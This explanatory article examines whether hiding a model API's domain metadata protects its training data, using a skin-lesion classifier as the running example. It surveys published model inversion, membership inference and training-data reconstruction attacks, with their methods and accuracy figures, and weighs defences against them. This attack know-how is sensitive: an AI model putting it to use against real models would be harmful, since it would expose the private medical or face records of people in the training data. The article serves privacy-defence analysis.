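# Does removing domain metadata from a model API protect its training data?

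## What does it mean to remove the domain from a model API?

A machine learning model learns a task from examples, which are often private, such as medical photographs, bank records or pictures of faces. An organisation that trains such a model usually keeps the examples to itself and offers only the finished model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send in an input and receive an answer. This does not fully protect the examples. Over the past decade, researchers have developed training-data inference attacks, which let someone who can only use a model learn something about its training data, such as whether it included a particular patient's record. Most of these attacks rely on the attacker knowing what the model is for. An easy defence might therefore be to let people use the model without publishing anything that reveals what it does.

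### A skin-lesion classifier with the labels taken off

Suppose a hospital has a model that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) provides suitable training data, with 10,015 close-up images of pigmented lesions in seven diagnostic classes: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas, vascular lesions, and one class for both actinic keratoses and Bowen's disease. A classifier trained on these images takes a picture of fixed size and returns a confidence vector, which is a list of seven probabilities that add up to one.

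For one image, a typical service might return melanoma 0.81, mole 0.12, benign keratosis 0.04, and so on. An unnamed API would return only 0.02, 0.01, 0.04, 0.00, 0.12, 0.81, 0.00, and the caller would have no way to tell what the sixth number refers to. Gu and Chen (2023), in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack*, write this as y = f(x), where x is the input array of numbers and y is the output array, both encrypted in transit.

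A model's domain is the kind of data it learned from and the task it performs. To remove the domain from the API, the hospital has to strip out four things, which together make up the domain metadata: the label names, the description of the input, the documentation, and any sample images supplied for testing. The input description specifies a photograph of a single lesion taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining skin). The documentation states the model's intended use and mentions the training dataset.

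Some things must stay when the domain is removed. A caller needs to know the height, width and colour channels of the input image, or the call fails. The caller can also see the number of outputs in the first response. The responses must stay accurate, or the service is useless. A table must still exist somewhere, probably in the doctor's software, to translate the sixth number back into "melanoma".

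Removing the domain also leaves the function f unchanged. The unnamed model has the same weights as the named one and returns the same probabilities, so any traces of the patients' photographs are still in it. The defence can only work by hiding the domain from the attacker.

### Access to the model and knowledge about it

Security researchers classify attackers partly by their access to the target model, which is the deployed model whose training data the attacker wants. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights, the numbers set during training. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the confidence vectors. Label-only access is even more limited, because the service returns only the winning class, which would be "class 6" for the hospital's unnamed model.

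Authors use these terms loosely. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves "black-box" for an attacker with little or no knowledge of the system. It calls an attacker "gray-box" if they hold data distributed like the training data, and "white-box" if they know both the training data and the model. Much of the attack literature uses "black-box" for any attacker who can only query the model. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a black-box attack but gives the attacker private data from the same distribution as the victim's. That attacker already knows the domain. A published result against a "black-box" model may therefore be weak evidence about a model whose domain is hidden, because removing the domain from an API leaves query access unchanged and is meant to deny the attacker matching data.

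### Three attacks on training data

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups model inversion and membership inference together as attacks that use a model to learn about its training data. Property inference belongs in the same group.

Model inversion reconstructs inputs that represent the model's training classes or examples. In a basic version, the attacker picks an output, say the sixth, and alters a starting image step by step to raise the sixth probability. The result resembles the class as a whole. NIST notes that inversion produces images similar in meaning to the training images but cannot directly recover them. How much that matters depends on the domain. In a face recogniser each class is one person, so the result resembles that person, while for the hospital's model it would resemble a typical melanoma. The starting image affects the result, and attackers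 prefer to start from auxiliary data, which they have collected because it resembles the target model's training data.

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, as in NIST's example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. The attack works because models tend to do better on examples they were trained on. The simplest version computes the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one, and classifies the record as a member if the loss is below a threshold. Another version uses shadow models and takes more computation. The attacker trains several imitations of the target on similar data, keeping track of which records went into each, and then trains a separate classifier to distinguish members from non-members by the models' outputs.

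Huang and colleagues tested a case almost identical to the hospital's. They trained a seven-class diagnosis model on HAM10000 and attacked it using five shadow models. The attack correctly identified whether a record was in the training data 65.7% of the time, with an AUC of 0.738. (AUC is the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing.) This is a real leak, though the attack is far from certain about any one patient. It also relied on knowing the domain, because the attacker needed lesion images to train the shadow models, and needed each image's correct diagnosis and the output it corresponded to in order to compute the loss.

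The same researchers tested label-only access on face models. They sent 30 noisy copies of each picture and measured how consistent the predicted label was. This attack reached an AUC of 0.602 against a race classifier, compared with 0.793 for an attack that used the full confidence vector. The comparison is rough because the classifier's accuracy was 98.1% in one experiment and 79.7% in the other, but it suggests that returning less information per query reduces the leak without eliminating it. Removing the names of the outputs is a separate measure, and a provider can use either one alone.

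In property inference, an attacker tries to learn a statistic of the whole training set, such as the share of records from one group. The HAM10000 images, for example, came from a referral centre in Vienna that sees high-risk patients and a skin cancer practice in Queensland whose patients typically have heavy sun damage. An attacker might want to know what share came from each. The usual method is again to train shadow models, but on datasets mixed in different proportions, and to learn how their outputs differ. This can harm the owner of the data, who may have had good reason to keep the mixture confidential, even if no individual is exposed.

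### The argument for withholding the domain

Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack with Concept Hierarchy*, ask whether removing domain information from model APIs could protect models from attacks of this kind. In the earlier version of the work, Gu and Chen explain at more length why it might. They argue that inversion refines seed images drawn from a domain like the target's, and does much worse with irrelevant seeds. Membership inference assumes the attacker knows the type and distribution of the training data, and hardly makes sense without the domain. Property inference needs shadow classifiers trained on tasks similar to the target's. All three depend on the attacker's prior, meaning what the attacker believes about the training data before accessing the model, so removing that prior should weaken them all.

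It is an attractive argument. The hospital would not have to retrain anything or give up any accuracy, and it would be answering three threats with one measure. There is also some evidence for the premise about inversion: Gu and Chen (2022), in *GAN-based Domain Inference Attack*, found that having suitable auxiliary data could change attack accuracy by up to about 30%. (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a type of network that generates images.)

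Researchers assumed the attacker knew the domain when they tested these attacks, but that does not show the attacks need it. Privacy tests have good reason to give the attacker good data, since a test against a weak attacker proves little. The results then cannot show how well a less-informed attacker would do. Without the domain, an attack might fail, or it might only become slower and less accurate, so the effect has to be measured separately for each attack.

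The argument also holds only if the attacker cannot learn the domain. Gu and Chen's two domain inference attacks, GDI and ADI, are designed to infer it from the model's responses alone, and Gu and colleagues conclude that ADI can find data relevant enough to improve model inversion noticeably. The attacker may not need to learn much, either. In the hospital's case, the defence depends on hiding a short description, "dermatoscope pictures of skin lesions". An attacker who guesses it can download HAM10000 for free as matching auxiliary data.

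### Which attackers it could stop

Any claim about a defence needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and already knows. Gu and Chen's attacker has black-box access to the model and knows the image size and the number of classes. The attacker can send any image of the right format and collect datasets from any public or private source, but cannot get the real training or test data. Because the traffic is encrypted, the attacker also cannot see legitimate users' queries, which would immediately reveal the domain. Gu and Chen exclude social engineering, or deceiving people to get the information. This makes sense in a study of what can be learned from the model itself, but a hospital assessing its own safety would have to consider it.

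Gu and Chen (2022) write that the closest practical cases of someone in this position are an attacker who has stolen the model file and one who has broken into a private API.

In the break-in scenario, an outsider has obtained a login for the hospital's service and finds an endpoint that accepts images and returns seven numbers. An outsider who bought the login in a batch of thousands may well not know what the endpoint is for, but its purpose is much easier to guess if the login came from the dermatology department. Either way, the hospital can log the queries, limit them, and cut them off.

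A thief who has the model file can do more than someone limited to the API, even if the file carries no labels. The thief can inspect the weights and run the model unmonitored, as many times as the hardware allows. The hospital's only remaining protections are the missing metadata and any safeguards built into the training.

Removing the domain does not protect against customers, because they already know it. When a clinic pays for lesion diagnosis, the employees who use the service and the contractors who connected it also know what the model does, and any of them could use that knowledge in a membership inference attack. The defence is even weaker for public models, because their documentation often names the training set. Huang and colleagues point to Detectron2, a collection of vision models from Facebook AI Research whose documentation lists the COCO image dataset as their training data,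 and to the model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face, which routinely list the training data. Gu and Chen also accept, in the 2022 paper, that it is reasonable to assume a knowledgeable attacker for public APIs. The defence could therefore help only with private or restricted models, and only against people who were never supposed to have access.

### Obscurity and Kerckhoffs's principle

Security through obscurity is protection that depends on outsiders not knowing how a system works or what it is. The standard objection comes from the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The second, as Petitcolas explains in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (2023), is that a cipher system should not depend on being kept secret, so that no harm is done if an enemy steals it. Everything except the key should be treated as public knowledge. Claude Shannon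 later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The principle matters in practice because enemies do get hold of systems, usually through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering, according to the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*.

Kerckhoffs's third requirement is, among other things, that the correspondents be able to change the key at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people often forget this clause. It causes the most trouble for a secret domain.

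A good encryption key is a random number that nobody can look up. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, and in a sound cipher, a nearly correct guess is no more useful than a completely wrong one. If the key leaks, the owner can replace it, and the old key won't decrypt messages sent after that.

An attacker may be able to work out the domain of the hospital's model. Suppose the attacker can think of 1,000 things an image classifier might plausibly be for. Picking out the right one takes about 10 bits of information, since log<sub>2</sub> 1,000 ≈ 10, and fewer if some uses are much more common than others. A nearly correct guess, such as "medical photographs", may also help, because a classifier tends to give more confident predictions when an image resembles its training data. The hospital can revoke a stolen login, but it cannot change the domain after a leak. The model will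 still diagnose skin lesions, and retraining it on the same images would not make the attacker forget that. Petitcolas argues that a security system should keep its secrets few and make them easy to replace. The domain is only one secret, but replacing it would mean building a different product.

Keeping the domain secret still has some value. An intruder who must query a model to find out what it does loses time and leaves entries in a log, and Kerckhoffs's principle limits what designers may rely on without requiring them to publish anything. But the hospital should not treat this secrecy as protection for its patients' records. It should assess the model against an attacker who knows exactly what it is, and count any confusion on the attacker's side as a bonus. The hospital could also add something closer to a real key by training the model on images disguised by a secret transformation,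 so that it gives sensible answers only to images disguised in the same way. The secret could be chosen at random, though changing it later would mean training the model again.

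## How much do reconstruction attacks depend on knowing the domain?

Hiding the domain seems likely to hinder model inversion more than any other attack. The attacker has to produce an image instead of judging an existing record, and there are far more possible images than any search could check, so knowing roughly what the target image looks like helps a great deal.

### Searching for an input the model is confident about

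Matt Fredrikson and colleagues published the basic attack on neural networks in 2015. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how to change each pixel to make the chosen output's probability rise fastest. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats until the probability stops rising. This is the reverse of training because the attacker adjusts the image while holding the weights fixed. Computing the gradient exactly requires white-box access.

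*Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2020) reports that this method beat random guessing on shallow networks with greyscale images, though the results were blurry, and failed completely on deep networks with colour images.

The search is difficult because there are so many possible images. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and nearly all settings of those numbers look like static. Training only requires sensible outputs on real photographs, so the model's output on static can be almost anything, including 99% confidence in melanoma. The search stops at the nearest image where the model's confidence peaks, and that image is usually meaningless. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of ten reconstruction attacks, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Fredrikson's method to make images that resemble random noise. A separate classifier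 still assigned them to the intended classes with over 90% confidence.

The search also ends near where it began, as Wen and colleagues note, so the starting image matters a great deal. An attacker who does not know the domain has to start from noise or from a picture of something else.

### Searching only among realistic images

Later attacks use a GAN to keep the search away from images that look like static. Its generator, G, turns a short list of random numbers, called a code z, into an image. Its discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image is real. The attacker trains both on auxiliary data, freezes them, and then adjusts z instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image G(z) that the generator can produce.

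Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, show that the leading attacks of this type all minimise the sum of a realism loss and an identity loss, with a weight to balance them. In KED-MI, the attack that Chen and colleagues developed, the sum for class k is:

L = −log D(G(z)) − λ · T<sub>k</sub>(G(z))

Here T<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the target model assigns to class k, and both terms are averages over several codes. The first term is large when the discriminator classifies the image as fake. The second term falls as T<sub>k</sub> rises.

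Chen and colleagues set λ to 100, which makes the second term dominate. Suppose one candidate looks real (D = 0.9) but the target gives it only 0.2 for the chosen class. Its loss is 0.1 − 20 = −19.9. A second candidate looks fake (D = 0.1) but gets 0.9 from the target, so its loss is 2.3 − 90 = −87.7, and the attack strongly favors it. With these settings, the results look like faces mostly because the generator was trained only to produce faces, and the realism loss contributes little.

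The auxiliary data has its main effect before the search begins, when the attacker trains the generator. In KED-MI, the attacker also runs the auxiliary images through the target model and trains the discriminator to predict the target's outputs as well as to spot fakes. This pushes the generator to keep the features the target uses to classify images. The attacker then searches for a range of codes for each class, since one person can appear in many different photographs.

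A generator trained on images that differ from the target model's training data can mislead the attacker. Chen and colleagues trained a target model on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the MNIST dataset and gave the attacker only the digits 5 to 9. An earlier generative attack, GMI, tended to produce a "6" when reconstructing a "0". The target model classified the result as a "0" with high confidence because its training data contained no sixes. A classifier trained on all ten digits recognised only 8% of GMI's reconstructions as the intended digits, compared with 68% of KED-MI's, even though both attacks had the same auxiliary data.

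An attacker in this position has no independent classifier and sees only the target's confidence. If the attacker used a face generator on the hospital's model, the search would probably return a face that the model gives a high sixth probability, and the attacker could not tell from the response that melanomas look different.

### What mismatched auxiliary data costs the attacker

Researchers usually measure these attacks on face recognition. They divide a dataset by person, train the target model on some people and give the attacker photographs of the others. A separate classifier, trained to recognize the same people as the target model, then identifies the person in each reconstruction. Attack accuracy is the share it identifies correctly. The classifier stands in for a human judge, but it can be wrong, as Wen and colleagues' example of static that a model classified with high confidence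 shows.

Researchers test mismatched data by training the generator on a different face dataset from the target model's. The target model is usually trained on CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. In these tests, the generator is usually trained on FFHQ, which has 70,000 photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr that vary more in age, ethnicity and background.

Chen and colleagues found that KED-MI's accuracy against a CelebA model fell from 72% to 36% with FFHQ and to 13% with FaceScrub, which, like CelebA, is a collection of celebrity photographs. They suggest that FaceScrub did worse because its images have lower resolution and many show poorly lit or partial faces. Even 13% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 people.

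Nguyen and colleagues repeated the FFHQ test with KED-MI and then improved the attack. Their version, LOMMA, maximises the raw score for the chosen class instead of its probability. It also trains several substitute models to imitate the target and looks for images that all of them assign to the chosen class. Against one CelebA model, LOMMA reached 77.3% with FFHQ, close to the 80.5% that the original KED-MI reached with matching data. A provider who relies on attackers having poor auxiliary data could lose much of that protection when someone publishes a better attack.

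These attacks need the model's weights, but BREP-MI, which Kahla, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022), needs only the class the model predicts. The attacker draws random codes until the generator produces an image that the target puts in the chosen class. The attacker then tests points on a small sphere around that code and moves away from any that fall outside the class. When every point falls inside, the attacker enlarges the sphere and continues, aiming to get deep inside the class, where images should be most typical of it. The attack takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries per class.

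| Tested by | Attack | Target's training data | Accuracy with other people from the same dataset | Accuracy with FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GMI, white-box | CelebA | 21% | 15% |
| Chen and colleagues | KED-MI, white-box | CelebA | 72% | 36% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | KED-MI, white-box | CelebA | 80.5% | 52.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | KED-MI with LOMMA, white-box | CelebA | 92.9% | 77.3% |
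| Kahla and colleagues | BREP-MI, label-only | CelebA | 75.7% | 46.0% |
| Kahla and colleagues | BREP-MI, label-only | PubFig83 | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| Kahla and colleagues | BREP-MI, label-only | FaceScrub | 35.7% | 39.2% |

The CelebA results give some support to hiding the domain. Kahla and colleagues also ran KED-MI on their CelebA model, where it scored 82% with full access to the weights. BREP-MI scored 75.7%, about 6 points lower, using only class numbers. Replacing the auxiliary faces lowered BREP-MI's score by about 30 points. The first comparison is rough because it involves two different algorithms, but the auxiliary data seems to have mattered more than access to the model.

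On the other two datasets, the attack worked better with FFHQ. Kahla and colleagues attribute this to the small number of people in the matching data, which covered 33 people for PubFig83 and 330 for FaceScrub, compared with 9,177 for CelebA. A generator trained on only 33 people has too few examples to produce new faces well. An attacker who knows only that a model recognises faces may therefore do better with a large, varied collection of faces than with a small one from the same source as the model's training data.

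*Breaking the Black-Box* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2024) describes an even easier attack. The attacker sees the confidence vector and otherwise knows only the model's task. The attacker downloads a pretrained generator instead of training one, then improves the codes by trial and error, without gradients. The generators were trained on FFHQ, MetFaces (faces in works of art) and a set of dog pictures, and the targets classified faces or dog breeds. Liu and colleagues report beating the best earlier attack with this level of access by more than 49% on CelebA and 58% on FaceScrub when the generator and target were trained on different datasets. In practice, an attacker may need to know only that the model classifies faces.

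Kahla and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's task, because it is usually disclosed for online models or can be inferred from the output labels. They also assume that an attacker who knows the task can find related public data. Removing the domain metadata is meant to keep the attacker from learning the task, and therefore from finding that data.

None of these experiments tests an attacker who doesn't know the domain. CelebA and FFHQ both consist of face photographs, which the researchers crop to the same size, and a generator trained on either can produce eyes, noses and hair. Faces differ from skin lesions much more than these two datasets differ from each other. Since changing the face dataset can halve the attack's accuracy, changing the subject would presumably reduce it more. The experiments don't show how much more, or whether an attacker could avoid the problem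 by training one generator on many kinds of picture. Gu and Chen designed their domain inference attacks for an attacker who starts without knowing the domain.

Wen and colleagues came closer to changing the subject matter when they attacked a model of handwritten digits using Kuzushiji-MNIST, a dataset of cursive Japanese characters, as the auxiliary data. They also replaced CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, with the broader CIFAR-100. The attacks that used GANs got only moderately worse. But the Japanese characters and digits in these datasets are all pale strokes on a black square, so the attacker still had a good idea of the format.

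### Do the pictures come from the model or from the auxiliary data?

If a generator can only draw faces, a convincing face is weak evidence of a leak, because it might show nothing about the people in the training data. Chen and colleagues checked for copying by finding the auxiliary photographs most similar to each target person, and the reconstructions were not copies of them. This check doesn't show how much of each reconstruction came from the target model.

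Wen and colleagues addressed this more directly. They reasoned that if the attacks were only filling in details from the auxiliary data, replacing that data should ruin the results, so the moderate losses suggest that something comes from the model. They also trained a model on faces, some of which had a black square in the bottom-right corner, and looked for the square in the reconstructions. It appeared clearly in those from GMI, which they call Revealer, and from DeepInversion. DeepInversion uses no auxiliary images, so the square in its reconstructions must have come from the model.

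An older attack, Inv-Alignment, failed the same kind of test. It works with black-box access by training a second network to turn confidence vectors back into images. Even when Wen and colleagues included marked faces in its auxiliary data, the square never appeared. Inv-Alignment also scored slightly better with auxiliary data from a different distribution. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID) was 330 with CIFAR-100 and 358 with data from the target's own distribution. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The 358 matches the paper's benchmark result for a face model, so it seems that pictures of animals and everyday objects worked as well as faces. Both scores are very poor, though, so they don't show that an attacker can do without the domain. The attack recovers almost nothing even with well-matched auxiliary data, so poorly matched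 data can't make it much worse.

In a further test, Wen and colleagues trained models on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 faces, and memorisation fell steadily as the sets grew. As it fell, GMI's reconstructions improved by FID, from 117 to 93, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the attack were recovering memorised faces. The researchers then took 1,000 target photographs and asked GPT-4o which of six reconstructions, one from each size of training set, looked most like each target. It chose the reconstruction from the model trained on 1,000 faces for 349 targets, and the one from the model trained on 20,000 for 54. FID may reflect how face-like the pictures look in general, while GPT-4o was judging their resemblance to a particular photograph. If so, the attacks do recover some memorised information, mixed with a good deal of general knowledge about faces.

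Still, none of the ten attacks reproduced a training set exactly. PLGMI, a strong GAN-based attack, produced 20,000 images from a model trained on 20,000 faces, but these clustered around a minority of the real ones. Only 18.5% of the training photographs were the closest match to any reconstruction. Wen and colleagues conclude that current attacks mostly capture general information about the training set rather than the details of individual examples.

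DeepInversion also shows that an attacker who has stolen the model file can make up for some of the missing domain knowledge. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of the signals passing through them during training. DeepInversion searches for images that produce the same statistics and follow some general rules about smoothness. The stored statistics roughly summarise the training images, and they remain in the file after the label names are removed.

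The summary is more useful for simple pictures. On MNIST digits, DeepInversion's FID was 65, better than the 83 that PLGMI achieved with auxiliary data. On CIFAR-10 the two were close, at 132 and 123. On CelebA, DeepInversion did far worse, at 235 against 85. When Wen and colleagues trained a face model without letting the stored statistics update, DeepInversion's score worsened to 312, which confirms that much of its information came from those statistics. FID is an imperfect guide, since some barely recognisable DeepInversion images scored better in the same benchmark than recognisable faces from Inv-Alignment. But the pattern suggests that withholding the domain would protect a stolen model trained on detailed photographs better than one trained on digits.

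### Recovering training examples from the weights

All of these attacks search for images that would make the model confident. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) instead searched for training examples that could have produced the model's weights. Their attack can return actual training images, and it led to the strongest theoretical argument for keeping the domain secret.

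The attack needs white-box access. In its basic form it applies to a network that sorts inputs into two classes, giving a positive output for one and a negative output for the other. Write θ for the list of all the weights, Φ(θ; x) for the output on input x, and y<sub>i</sub> for the correct label of example i, which is +1 or −1. If training continues long enough, then under certain conditions the weights approach a direction in which they satisfy this equation:

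θ = Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> y<sub>i</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub>Φ(θ; x<sub>i</sub>)

The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub>Φ(θ; x<sub>i</sub>) lists how much the output on example i would change if each weight changed slightly. The equation describes the finished weights as a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples. The multipliers λ<sub>i</sub> are never negative, and they are zero except for examples on the margin, the ones closest to the boundary between the classes. The attack can therefore recover only those examples.

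The attacker knows θ but not the examples or the multipliers. Haim and colleagues start with random candidates, at least twice as many as there were training examples, and adjust them until the right-hand side is as close as possible to θ. They add a penalty for negative multipliers and another for pixel values outside the range −1 to 1. The second penalty relies on a little domain knowledge, namely that the data are images on a known scale.

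One reason to expect this to work is that there are more equations than unknowns, which would normally be enough to determine the answer. One of their networks had about 4.07 million weights, each of which supplies one equation. It was trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so 1,000 candidates give about 3.07 million unknowns.

The attack worked on a small scale. Haim and colleagues trained networks on 500 images, either to tell animals from vehicles or odd digits from even ones, and recovered dozens of recognisable training images. Ordinary model inversion on the same networks gave blurry composites. In a toy test with 20 points in two dimensions, the new attack recovered all 20 with no prior, whereas inversion recovered 7. For the image tests, though, the researchers ran the attack 100 times and picked the best reconstructions by comparing them with the real training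 images, a comparison an attacker could not make.

They could not fully explain why the search kept finding the real training set when nothing guaranteed that it was the only solution.

### Why false training sets can fit equally well

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that the real training set is one of infinitely many solutions to the reconstruction problem, and gives simple rules for making new ones.

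The rules depend on activation patterns. The networks are made of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive signal unchanged and output zero otherwise. An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. Among inputs with the same pattern, the gradient in Haim and colleagues' equation has the form Ax + c, where A and c are fixed. If several examples share a pattern and a label, their combined contribution is, apart from the sign of the label:

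A(Σ λ<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>) + c(Σ λ<sub>i</sub>)

These examples affect the weights only through the weighted sum of their positions and their total multiplier. Any other set of examples with the same two totals fits the equation equally well. Counting equations is therefore misleading, since many of them repeat the same information.

The split lemma replaces one example with two. For example, the point (1,0) with multiplier 4 can become (1,3) with multiplier 1 and (1,−1) with multiplier 3. The multipliers still add up to 4, and the weighted sum is still (4,0), because 4 × (1,0) = 1 × (1,3) + 3 × (1,−1). The attacker therefore cannot use the equation to distinguish the two versions, even though the real example was at neither of the new points. The merge lemma does the reverse, replacing two examples with their weighted average.

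The two examples in a merge must share a label and an activation pattern, and both new points in a split must keep the original's activation pattern and classification. If the move from (1,0) to (1,3) switched a neuron on or off, A and c would change and the totals would no longer balance. Keeping the same activation pattern normally limits how far apart the new points can be.

A false training set can be arbitrarily far from the real one if some direction in the input space is at right angles to every training example. In MNIST, for example, a corner pixel that is black in every training image gives such a direction. In a fully trained two-layer network, each first-layer weight vector is a combination of training examples, so it has no component in that direction either. Changing the corner pixel by any amount therefore leaves every neuron's activation the same. Refael and colleagues use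 this to prove that for any distance r, there is a false training set in which every point is more than r away from every real example. The false examples also lie on the margin, so an attacker who learned the margin's value still could not rule them out. If the real examples extend only slightly in that direction, the possible distance is finite but grows as that extent shrinks.

The distance in this theorem overstates the protection. Each false example in the proof is a real example plus a multiple of the unused direction. In the MNIST case, that would be a real digit with an absurd value in one corner. An attacker who has the weights can find the directions that affect no first-layer neuron and remove them from every candidate, which in the simplest case would recover the real examples. The attacker would have to assume that the real data had nothing in those directions, but this is much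 weaker than knowing the domain. Merges, and splits in other directions, are harder to undo because they change parts of the image that the network does use.

Refael and colleagues also argue that longer training makes the attack less reliable, because a network closer to the ideal solution leaves more room for splitting. But Haim and colleagues had found in practice that more training gave better reconstructions. Both could be true, because longer training makes the equation more accurate, which helps an attacker who can rule out false solutions, and Haim and colleagues' attacker knew the range of the pixels.

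### What happens without knowledge of the input range

Refael and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether a search would reach the false solutions, which the theorem does not show. In the first, they placed 500 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions and trained a two-layer network to separate them into two classes. They then ran the attack with starting candidates on spheres of different radii. A starting radius far from 1 represented an attacker who did not know where the data lay.

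Every run ended with the attacker's objective between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions differed greatly and got further from the real points as the starting radius moved away from 1. The attacker could not have used the objective to tell a good run from a bad one. The runs do not directly demonstrate the theorem, because its false solutions have an objective of exactly zero, but they do show how much the result depends on the starting point.

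The second experiment used the three-layer network that Haim and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 images. Refael and colleagues modified it to behave as if a fixed amount had been added to every pixel before training, then attacked it without any penalty on pixel values. The reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images when the shift was 0.5, but the attack failed entirely when the shift was 5. Its outputs then looked like averages of several training images, as expected from the merge lemma.

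They could do this without retraining the network. A neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by its weights w and adds a number b, called the bias. If u is added to the input, subtracting w·u from the bias cancels the change. For example, with w = (2,1), b = 1 and input (1,0), the neuron computes 2 + 1 = 3. Adding 5 to both parts of the input raises the weighted sum from 2 to 17. Since w·u is 15, the new bias is −14, and the neuron still computes 3.

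Refael and colleagues propose a secret shift of this kind as a defence. Its advantages over keeping the domain secret are that the provider loses no accuracy, can choose the shift at random, and can change it later by editing the biases, although a copy stolen before the change would keep the old shift. The software that prepares the images has to use the shift, so anyone who steals that software along with the model gets the shift too. If the provider adds the same amount to every pixel, an attacker has only one number to guess and could try many values. A different amount for each pixel would be much harder to guess.

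In these experiments, "domain" means the region of the input space where the data lie, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. The defence hides that region but not the subject of the pictures, which an unnamed API is supposed to hide. A lesion photograph with 5 added to every pixel is still a lesion photograph. Callers of an unnamed API, however, would normally need to know what range of values to send. An attacker who knew that range and later stole the file would have the kind of prior that Haim and colleagues used, unless the server added a secret shift of its own. The experiments therefore do not test an attacker who knows the input format but not the task.

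Refael and colleagues also acknowledge that their defences do not provably prevent reconstruction, because an attacker might be able to learn about the domain from the model itself, a question they leave open. For example, an attacker could feed ordinary photographs to the model at many brightness levels and look for the level at which its answers begin to vary sensibly. If this worked, the attacker would learn the shift without any documentation.

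Their proofs concern attacks in which the attacker reads the weights and searches for examples that satisfy the training equation, and the unlimited-distance theorem covers only two-layer networks. This kind of attack has also done poorly on larger models. When Wen and colleagues ran it against a deep face-recognition network trained on 20,000 images, its FID was 315, not much better than the 337 for Fredrikson's original search. A hospital that keeps its weights private is not exposed to this attack. If its model file leaks, it also has to consider attacks that search through a generator, which the false solutions in these proofs do not stop.

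## Do membership inference, property inference and model copying need the domain?

Unlike model inversion, which can start with only a model, membership inference starts with a record, and the record usually reveals the domain. For example, an attacker who wants to find out whether a patient's photograph was in a hospital's training data must already have the photograph, and can see that it shows a skin lesion.

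Gu and Chen argue that membership inference hardly makes sense without the domain. This is true for an attacker who finds an unnamed model and has no particular record to test, but not for one who starts with a particular person's record. An attacker who has a lesion photograph from a politician's medical file can send it to any service that accepts images of the right size, without knowing what the service is for.

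Hiding the domain still hinders this attacker. The photograph does not show which of the seven outputs is the correct diagnosis, and one photograph is not enough for the strongest attacks, which use a collection of similar images. A positive result may also do less damage. In NIST's example, membership of a medical study is sensitive because the attacker knows which disease was studied. Membership of an unknown model's training set reveals less, although a photograph of a melanoma already strongly suggests the disease.

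### How shadow models judge a record

The simplest membership attack applies the same confidence threshold to every record. It can mistake easy pictures for training data, because any competent model will be confident about a typical mole whether or not it trained on that picture. Attackers can correct for this by using shadow models to estimate how confident a model would be about each picture if it had not trained on it.

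The standard version is the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. As Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, the attacker first gives the image a score:

s = z<sub>correct</sub> − (the largest other z)

The z values are logits, the raw outputs that a classifier converts into probabilities. The attacker then trains shadow models with the same design and task as the target, but without the image in their training data, and records the score each one gives the image. Suppose these scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the target gives the image a score of 3.0. That is 2.5 standard deviations above the average. An image that was not a member would score that high only about 0.6% of the time, so the attacker concludes that this one probably is a member.

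All of this takes data. Against the hospital, the attacker would need enough diagnosed lesion photographs to train a whole set of lesion classifiers.

### When the attacker has no similar records

Thaker and colleagues studied what happens when the attacker has no examples of the class they want to test. They had auditors in mind, since an auditor checking whether a model was trained on child sexual abuse images cannot legally collect such images to train shadow models. An attacker who does not know what data to collect has a similar problem.

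In their main experiment, the researchers trained a target model on half of CIFAR-100, with its pictures sorted into 20 broad classes. They gave the attacker the other half with one class removed, tested the attack on that class, and repeated this for all 20. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of non-members by mistake, LiRA found an average of only 1.4% of members, compared with 1% for random guessing.

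LiRA fails because a shadow model trained without a class gives the correct label almost no probability for every image in that class. Any confidence the target model has in that label then looks like evidence of membership, even for images the target never trained on.

In 2023, Bertran and colleagues published a membership inference attack that uses quantile regression. The attacker trains a single network on images that were not in the target's training data. For each image being tested, the network predicts the score that only 1% of similar non-members would exceed. If the target's actual score is higher, the attacker classifies the image as a member. The attack found 3.8% of members on average, and up to 11 times as many as LiRA in individual classes.

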